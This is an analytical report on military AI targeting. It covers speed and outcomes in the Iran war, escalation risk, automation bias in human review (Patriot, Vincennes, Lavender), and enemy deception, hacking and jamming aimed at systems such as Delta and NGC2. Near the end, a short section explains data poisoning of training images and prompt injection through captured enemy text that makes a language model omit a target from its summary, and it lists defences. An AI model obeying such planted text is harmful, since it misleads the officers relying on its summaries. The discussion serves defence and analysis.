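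Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the 13,000 strikes "using AI at scale" but asked whether the supply chains existed to sustain such a fight for months or years, Harper reports. The war also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One. By August the fighting was draining US military stocks, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*.

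People who favor faster operations have two good replies. Hitting launchers early can save interceptors, which may be scarcer than bombs. Software can also help with supply, as Stanley is now trying to do with Maven. In both cases, the speed of targeting matters less than what a commander targets and whether the weapons will last.

### Striking targets and winning wars

The campaign against Iran hit its targets quickly but has still not produced a clear victory. President Trump had ordered the military to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. Caine said the military had achieved those objectives in 38 days, according to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). But Trump's aims also included making sure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). Hegseth had also named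 Iran's threat to shipping among the reasons for the war.

Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, judges that the United States won nearly every engagement but is losing the war. Shuker and Milburn (2026) wrote in July, in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". In August, six months after the war began, Iran's nuclear programme was still unresolved, according to Ben Ari. In November, commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was about 65 percent below its pre-war level, according to Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026). Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over", while attacks on tankers and the American blockade of Iran's ports continued.

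Other analysts see a better result. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* argues that Tehran is losing in the long run, and that the task now is to consolidate the allies' gains and keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023. The strikes may have succeeded if the aim was to weaken Iran's forces for some years, but by November they had not changed Iran's behaviour at sea or ended its nuclear programme.

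Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted something like this in 2020. They argued that an enemy facing a force that is very good at solving one problem will try to change the problem, and that wars may drag on with ambiguous results. Iran could not match American targeting, but to disrupt shipping it only had to make the strait too dangerous for most ships. A few mines and occasional attacks on tankers can do that, and finding more fixed targets faster does little to stop them.

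This is only one war, and many wars dragged on before anyone had AI. A slower campaign might have gone worse, with more Iranian missiles getting through. Maven also isn't to blame for the choice of war aims. But the case shows that a force can operate much faster than its enemy and still lack a way to turn that advantage into the settlement it wants.

### The risk of unintended escalation

Speed is more dangerous when both sides have it and neither wants a war. Suppose one country's software detects drones near its missile bases and recommends moving the launchers out of their shelters. The other country's software detects the moving launchers, classifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking within ten minutes. Each recommendation may be reasonable given the data, but ten minutes may be too short for either government to find out that the drones were on a routine flight.

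Fear of a fast opponent can make this worse. A country that expects to lose its launchers in the first hours of a war has a reason to fire them early, or to let local commanders fire without asking. CSET describes a similar danger in cyber defence, where the use of machine learning could drive states into more aggressive and destabilising engagements. The simulations in which language models tended to escalate add slightly to this concern.

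There is no public case of two AI systems starting a fight between countries, but the Iran war produced an example of a mistake made under pressure. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that automation caused the mistake. The two countries could treat it as an accident because they were allies, but rivals might not have done so.

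Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the usual picture of runaway machines, because decisions about war involve ambiguous data and contested judgement, which organisations find hard to automate. Faster analysis can also make a crisis safer. If a missile will land in fifteen minutes and the staff needs ten to confirm the warning, leaders have five minutes to decide. If software cuts the confirmation to one minute, they have fourteen, and can use the extra nine to check the warning with another sensor or telephone the other side. They could also launch a counterattack nine minutes sooner, and an opponent cannot tell which they plan to do.

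## Do the people who approve the output really check it?

When software confirms a missile warning nine minutes sooner, the extra time prevents mistakes only if somebody uses it to check. Armed forces that use AI for targeting usually respond to concerns about errors by pointing out that a person approves every target. How well this protects against errors depends on what that person does before approving.

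Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a pontoon truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when nobody watches the bend in the river because the software has flagged nothing there. An approval procedure can catch only errors of commission, because in an error of omission there is no output to review. Similarly, Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that software may determine which options reach commanders before they begin to weigh them.

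People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject sound advice because it came from a machine. Rejecting a correct warning that a building is a hospital can be just as deadly.

Rare errors are especially hard to watch for. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 targets in a shift. If 5 percent are wrong, each shift includes two or three errors, which gives the analyst a reason to keep looking. If one in a thousand is wrong, an error comes up about once every 20 shifts, after the analyst has approved hundreds of sound targets in a row. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

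Frequent warnings that mean nothing can have the same effect. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

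### What a real check requires

An approval is a formal step in which someone with the right authority signs or clicks. It works as a check only if the reviewer could change the outcome, which requires enough time, information from outside the recommendation, and the authority to refuse.

Twenty reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift without a break have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. At 5,000 targets, the highest daily capacity claimed for Maven, they would have less than three minutes each. Fourteen minutes may be enough to check a tank in open desert but far too little to find out who lives in a block of flats. The average matters less for deliberate targets, because reviewers can spread that work over the weeks before a campaign.

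The next table shows how many wrong targets get through review under different assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, because armed forces do not appear to publish how many errors their reviewers catch.

| Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 |

The last row shows how better software could lead to more wrong strikes. If developers cut the errors from 50 to 20, but the reviewers relax and catch 30 percent of them instead of 80, they approve 14 wrong targets instead of 10.

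More time does not help a reviewer who has only the machine's own evidence. If a fuel depot's record is out of date, rereading it will not show that refugees have moved in, but a recent drone image or a call to somebody who knows the area could.

Authority to refuse is hard to keep, because even good reviewers will often be wrong when they refuse. Suppose they catch 40 of the 50 wrong nominations but also reject 10 percent of the 950 sound ones. They would then refuse 135 targets, 95 of them sound. A commander who later learns this may see the reviewers as an obstacle and press them to approve more, even though they also prevented 40 wrong strikes.

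The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when people who dispute a computer's output have no power to overrule it. A faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, made it look as if money was missing from local branches, and the authorities wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as an example of automation bias, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

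### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to a British Ministry of Defence summary quoted in The Register (2004). Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew had reason to believe their battery was the target and had very little time to decide. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had also failed. In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

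Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in that war. Two hit allied aircraft, and the other nine appear to have destroyed Iraqi missiles. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that an official review called the system a "substantial success". The crews' trust was therefore understandable, but almost one launch in five killed people on their own side.

The army's training had also made the error harder for crews to catch. For 12 years it had taught Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied, according to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had too much autonomy and could not combine its radar data with that of other sensors, SpaceNews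 reported. The crews could intervene, but they had little to check the classification against. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that with an inadequately trained crew, an automated system is "a de facto fully automated system".

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* made the reverse mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them to attack.

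Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can do as much harm as accepting it. But the crew may not have distrusted the computer. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and people who expected an air attack may have misread their screens.

A general instruction to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute much of the difference to the two services, because the army's procedures for Patriot favoured the system and the navy's for Aegis favoured the human. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to both accidents, although he accepts that people at the scene also made errors.

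Both cases come from air defence, where crews may have only seconds. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. An analyst reviewing buildings on Maven usually has more time than a Patriot crew, but may have to judge something much less visible than an aircraft's course.

### What the experiments found

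The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

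People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving advice from AI. The rate was 25 percent among those with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge makes them more discerning.

But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and many participants had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The results are therefore better evidence about who takes a machine's advice than about who trusts the machine too much.

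In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all trials, including those with correct advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

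The cadets also rightly gave more weight to an adviser that had been well tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, according to the study, but this may overstate their distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

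In an experiment closer to real targeting, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers call this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the study's abstract, which appears in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference.

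That result is evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to computers. It does not show that they would catch a computer's errors, because the experiment varied the source of the advice and not its quality. Reviewers could trust software less than they trust colleagues and still miss most of the wrong targets suggested by either.

Australian researchers did vary whether the software was right. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might be carrying a rifle or only a camera. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some false ones and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly,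 but with 81 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong.

In the West Point and Australian experiments, people could check the advice by looking at the aircraft or the person, but reviewers who must decide whether a name belongs to a militant cannot. The West Point participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the software's yellow box first. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not test what happens ten hours into a shift.

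AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in health care tests, AI assistance made people perform either slightly better or much worse, and that experts often struggled to recognise and recover from its mistakes.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, a degree of human control and international oversight. The survey didn't test how well officers check AI output, which is harder to study than trust, and an officer with these sensible views could still approve a wrong target at the end of a long shift.

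### Gospel and Lavender

The most serious public claims about careless review concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, a figure that the Brussels research institute GRIP (2025) repeats. Sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were not militants.

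At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it would have been marked by mistake. A reviewer who checked only whether the target was a man would catch the error if a militant's old phone now belonged to a woman, but not if it belonged to his brother.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It does not appear to have published records of review times or errors that would let outsiders test either account.

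Later evidence has weakened the 20-second claim but has not settled whether it is true. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and write that early reports of reviewers having only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. The two accounts may also describe different stages of review, since an analyst could spend an hour on a file that a senior officer then approves in 20 seconds.

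A reviewer who accepts weak evidence under orders is not showing automation bias. Training that reviewer to be more sceptical would change little, because the commander who set the standard of evidence would have to raise it.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about automation bias. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, more than 180 times the rate. The law does not require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and in the past they often held back, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Reviewers who ask only whether each target is lawful could judge every one correctly and still approve far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky leaves open whether forces in a war as bitter as Gaza's would have destroyed much less without the software.

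### What could improve the checks

The easiest remedy is to show the age and uncertainty of the data beside each recommendation. A reviewer who sees that nobody has confirmed a building's use for ten years knows what to check, and such a prompt might have helped at Minab. Longer explanations are riskier because they can persuade people as well as inform them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make users verify the output themselves. For example, reviewers could classify an image before the software shows its label, at least for a sample of targets.

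A second reviewer helps a lot if the two are independent. If each catches 80 percent of errors, two of the 50 wrong nominations get past both, and if each catches 30 percent, about 25 do. But with the same 20 people, each review would get seven minutes instead of 14. And if the first reviewer missed ten errors because the file was out of date, a second reviewer with the same file would probably miss all ten. The second reviewer should use a different source and not see the first one's verdict.

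Supervisors can also plant errors, much as airport security services put images of fake weapons on X-ray screens. This gives reviewers something to find and lets supervisors measure how much they miss. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80 percent, plus or minus roughly 11 percentage points. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. In a live operation, someone must also make sure that a fake target never reaches a weapon, so exercises are a safer place to start.

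Armed forces mention training most often as a remedy. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the US Army began developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators in early 2026. The course focuses on using the system to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster. The army is also adding Maven to courses for more senior officers. Eight hours may be enough to learn the interface, but the announcement does not mention practice at spotting wrong recommendations.

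The West Point results suggest that military education can help. The cadets still made fewer errors than the civilians after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the study cannot prove that training was the reason, partly because the civilians took the test in 2022, three years earlier. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that operators also need regular practice without the software, or they will lose the skills they need to question it. A single course can also go out of date, as when the Pentagon replaced the language models in Maven. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organisations maintain qualification standards for users. They describe how Tesla used a software update to try to make drivers pay more attention to its driver-assistance system. The update came with a written summary, which drivers could ignore, but no training.

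Commanders can also compare how often reviewers refuse targets with how often the software is wrong. If tests show that 50 in every 1,000 nominations are wrong but reviewers refuse only one in 1,000, they are approving at least 49 wrong targets for every 1,000 nominations.

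## What happens when the enemy deceives the system or cuts its links?

Most of the errors described so far were accidents, such as a farm truck that resembled a pontoon truck or a record that nobody updated. An enemy also causes errors on purpose, and changes methods once the software or its users can recognise the old ones. An enemy driver, unlike a farmer, has a reason to repaint a truck that a model has learned to recognise. An accuracy figure from last year's tests therefore measures performance against the methods the enemy used then.

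Deception also weakens safeguards that work against accidental errors. In the earlier survey of 10,000 vehicles, requiring two sensors to agree raised precision to about 77 percent, because independent sensors rarely make the same mistake. If the enemy adds 100 dummy launchers that trigger each sensor as often as real ones do, both sensors flag 81 of the dummies, along with 81 real launchers and 25 other vehicles. Precision falls to about 43 percent because the dummies are designed to cause the same mistake in both sensors.

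The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on this contest, because each side has had years to study how the other finds its targets.

### How Ukraine's Delta system works

Delta, Ukraine's main battle management system, grew out of a digital map that a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began in 2016. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, fixed cameras and other sensors with reports from troops at the front. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, also list radio intercepts. During the 2022 attack on Kyiv, Delta also included tips from civilians who saw tanks passing their homes.

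The two reporters watched Delta at work in an underground command post. Coloured frames marked objects on live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. When a red frame appeared around a running Russian soldier, a duty officer entered the coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. A battalion chief of staff told them that the time from a report to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

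CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that drone video feeds straight into Delta, so operators can add targets to its map almost immediately. A convincing decoy can reach the map just as fast. Delta's main protection is that each object carries an image and details of its source, so users can contact whoever reported it. It also keeps old data. One officer showed reporters when Ukrainian forces had first seen a howitzer, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. If such a record showed several direct hits but no visible damage, the staff would have good reason to suspect a decoy.

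AI detection lets Delta's users search far more video than they could watch. In 2024 the Avengers computer-vision platform was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to CSIS. Military personnel were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, or about 140,000 a week. These figures suggest that people still supplied most of the information, though they are not strictly comparable because the larger one probably includes trenches and other positions.

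### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage lowers a detector's hit rate, and decoys lower its precision. They work well together because adjusting the detection threshold to counter one makes the other more effective. If analysts lower the threshold to find launchers under nets, they also flag more decoys, and if they raise it to exclude poor decoys, they miss more launchers.

Russian forces combine decoys with concealment. They have placed deliberately visible dummy weapons near much better hidden real ones, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. A drone operator who mistakes the dummy for a real launcher may stop searching. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes fake air defence positions along roads in occupied territory. Besides attracting attacks, these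 could lead Ukrainian planners to route drones around undefended roads.

Some camouflage targets the software. Russian crews have painted vehicles with vivid stripes, which make them look unlike a model's training images. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys, who expects any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life". Developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the model, and the crews could then repaint in a new pattern. The crews probably have the easier job, although bright stripes may help a person watching the video spot the vehicles.

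Ukrainian sources disagree about how well automatic detection works. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk told Livingstone that it detects less than half of targets because of camouflage, but that it suits large offensives, in which targets are in the open. According to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, the defence ministry reported in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video, taking 2.2 seconds per object. UNITED24 Media also reported that developers were still working on night detection at the time.

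Both claims could be true, because Matviyuk was speaking about targeting by drones, while the ministry was describing a platform that analyses video from many sources. The ministry has not explained how it counted the equipment that Avengers missed, which is the hard part of measuring any hit rate.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI recognition software can also counter some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need constant updates from the battlefield. Ukraine's unmanned systems supply more than 50,000 video streams a month, and an army at peace has no comparable source of data.

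Researchers outside the war have trouble finding even a few suitable pictures. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a 2026 study of military vehicle recognition, tested models on vehicles under branches, nets and multispectral camouflage, which works against more than one kind of sensor. The study used only 69 images of multispectral camouflage, covering four vehicle types. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and clearly visible, so the test mainly measured whether a model could tell similar types apart, whereas a drone operator searching a forest from above first has to find the vehicle.

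### False signals and false reports

An enemy can make a decoy more convincing by faking other evidence for it. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls being sent to make a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, when the Ukrainians knew Russian forces were listening. If a drone films dummy vehicles and an intercepted radio message then mentions a unit at the same place, fusion software may link the two and raise its estimate of the probability that the unit is there. This has the same effect as counting one report twice, because both pieces of evidence come from the same deception. Staff can guard against this by looking for evidence that would be hard to fake, such as weeks of supply traffic.

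An accurate report can also mislead people who misunderstand what it records. In September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained that foreign leaders were treating Delta's markers as evidence that Russia had occupied a village. He said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Delta system only tracks enemy in specific settlements* (2025) that the system only notes where enemy soldiers have entered. That could mean three to five people whom Ukrainian troops had killed by evening. He had a political interest in playing down Russian gains, but entering a village is different from holding it.

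Russian forces have sent soldiers to raise flags in places they did not hold. Since June 2026, Russian sources have also used AI to insert soldiers and flags into video. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, counts at least 35 suspected examples by the end of August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them with high confidence.

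Map-makers normally check such videos by matching buildings and roads to a known location, but these often pass because the village in the background is real. Analysts have to examine the people and flags instead, or look for fresh drone footage of the same street. The institute found signs of a grassroots effort by bloggers and some units, and the videos mainly target the public. But some units may be using them to convince their own commanders that they have met their deadlines. One regimental commander reportedly lost his post after his unit published an altered video. A headquarters therefore needs to check reports from its own side too, especially when it punishes units for bad news.

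### Altered training data and hostile text

Retraining a model on recent images helps it keep up with the enemy, but the enemy may have staged some of the scenes in those images. If analysts mistakenly label dummy launchers as real, the next version of the model will be more likely to make the same mistake.

In data poisoning, someone with access to the training data deliberately changes images or labels so that the model later makes particular mistakes. These mistakes may be hard to notice if the model performs normally otherwise. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each image came from, restricting who can change the labels and comparing every new model with its predecessor on a protected set of test images. Those tests can still miss a fault that appears only under conditions the test images don't include.

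DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says researchers have confirmed the risk of data poisoning in theory and in controlled tests, but nobody has demonstrated it in military operations. The agency considers the risks to fielded battlefield systems "largely unknown". Its SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks such systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in 2025 that there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that these systems are safe.

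Language models give the enemy another way to deceive the system because they read text the enemy may have written. A captured order, a website or an intercepted message could contain words that the model treats as an instruction instead of material to summarise, which security researchers call prompt injection. In the river example, such an instruction might make the model leave the pontoon column out of its summary. Officers who read only the summary would miss the strange passage, which they would probably notice in the original.

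Developers can guard against prompt injection by keeping outside text separate from the user's instructions and by preventing a model that reads outside text from changing records or sending orders. Neither measure protects against an ordinary lie in a captured document, so staff still have to ask who wrote the document and whether anything else supports its claims. There appears to be no public case of a successful prompt injection in combat.

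### Do more sensors make deception harder?

The usual reply to these concerns is that a force with many different sensors is hard to fool. A painted wooden launcher may deceive a camera, but to fool the other sensors it also needs the right heat, radar reflection and radio traffic. This makes each decoy more expensive, so the enemy can afford fewer.

A November 2026 test of ways to disguise sea drones supports this argument. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes a pattern that an attacker could print and attach to the hull. When the researchers had full knowledge of the camera's detection model, the pattern hid the boat from a small model in 6 of 33 images and from a large one in 8 of 35. It never made either model label the boat as something harmless. Against a different type of model, which the researchers had not used to design the pattern, it hid the boat only 5 to 8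 percent of the time.

A boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, so software can flag radar tracks that have no matching camera detection. The researchers assumed such a check was in place. In practice, weather would produce false alarms, since glare and spray raised the camera's miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

Suppose a port has 500 ordinary boats and five disguised attackers. If the camera misses 10 percent of the ordinary boats and one of the attackers, the check flags 51 boats, only one of which is an attacker. The crew is better off than if that attacker had vanished from the picture, but it still needs time to investigate the flagged boats, and using up that time may be enough for the enemy.

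Using different types of sensors helps most against camouflage and cheap decoys. It does little to correct a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate reports, such as the belief that three soldiers seen in a village have captured it. It also offers little protection against an intruder who can change the shared record after the sensors have reported.

### The US Army's warning about its own prototype

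In September 2025 an internal US Army memo warned that intruders could get into the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command system, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. NGC2 is separate from Maven.

Gabriele Chiulli, the army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, concluded that the army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. "We cannot control who sees what," he wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance, and no log recorded what users did. The army had not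 assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system".

An intruder who can only read the map learns what the other side has found and can move anything it hasn't found. An intruder who can also edit the map could delete the pontoon column or change a friendly unit's symbol to an enemy one. Without logs, the staff would not know which records the intruder had changed and might have to distrust them all.

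The army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. He told Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, that developers had fixed many of them within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. To the army's credit, its own reviewer found the problems in a prototype. But the army does not appear to have published a second assessment that would let outsiders check the repairs.

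By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that security teams now scan software continuously. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and isolated it while staff investigated. This clearly improves on having no logs, although every new application and update gives the teams more to check.

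Delta gives each level of command access to different data. Its developers also built an encrypted environment for soldiers' own phones that lets administrators erase military data if a phone is lost, but its use was voluntary when CSIS described it. In November 2022 Russian sources claimed to have hacked Delta, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied any intrusion, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry* (2022). Even a false claim of this kind can do damage if it persuades soldiers to stop trusting Delta's map.

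### When the links fail

Jamming can make the common picture wrong without adding false data to it. Suppose the brigade on the river loses contact with its division when the pontoon column is 20 kilometres from the bend. Twenty minutes later, the brigade's own drone shows the column 10 kilometres away. The division's map still shows it 20 kilometres away, so its staff think they have forty minutes to approve a strike when they have twenty. If the brigade has meanwhile moved its reserve to the bend, the division's map shows nobody there, and someone could approve artillery fire on friendly troops.

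Showing the age of each symbol would help here too. When the connection returns, the software also has to recognise old tracks so that it does not display them as new sightings.

Delta stores its data on servers abroad, which protects the data from Russian missiles but makes Delta dependent on an internet connection. At the front, that usually means Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. On 24 July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX cut off Starlink along the whole front for two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote that crews flew missions without video. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company's system gathers video from thousands of drone crews, as saying that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone".

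Russian forces had a longer interruption in February 2026, when SpaceX and Ukraine blocked unregistered terminals. Most Russian command posts lost their video feeds, according to a Russian war correspondent quoted in The Insider's *No connection*, and some troops went back to radios and field telephones. Decisions slowed, especially those about moving targets. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said he could now intercept Russian drone pilots' radio messages, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*. A force that loses a link and falls back on radio can therefore be overheard as well as slowed.

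By one estimate, Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week after the cut-off. A more cautious estimate is 49 square kilometres. NATO officials linked the gains to the lost connections, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported that Russian troops began to adapt within days by using other satellites and mesh networks, in which radios relay data to one another. The Kyiv Independent judges Starlink far more important to Ukraine's way of fighting than to Russia's, so a similar loss would probably hurt Ukraine more.

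Both armies also look for ways around jamming. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam. Their share of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones rose from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Odessa Journal reports that Russia resumed jamming Starlink in 2026 and that Ukraine responds by locating and destroying the jammers.

Partial jamming can be more effective than cutting a link. In the US Army's Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, soldiers playing the enemy weakened the 4th Infantry Division's NGC2 connections just enough to make the equipment seem faulty. The division's soldiers tried to repair it and did not initially turn on the sensors that would have detected the jamming, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*. Developers are working on software that recognises the pattern and warns users.

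### Working without the network

Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system loses its functions gradually as parts of it fail. A headquarters can achieve this mainly by keeping a copy of the map, the detection models and recent data on its own computers. If a brigade loses its link to the division, it can then still process video from its own drones. In response to the Starlink outage, Dmitriev likewise called for local systems that do not need the internet.

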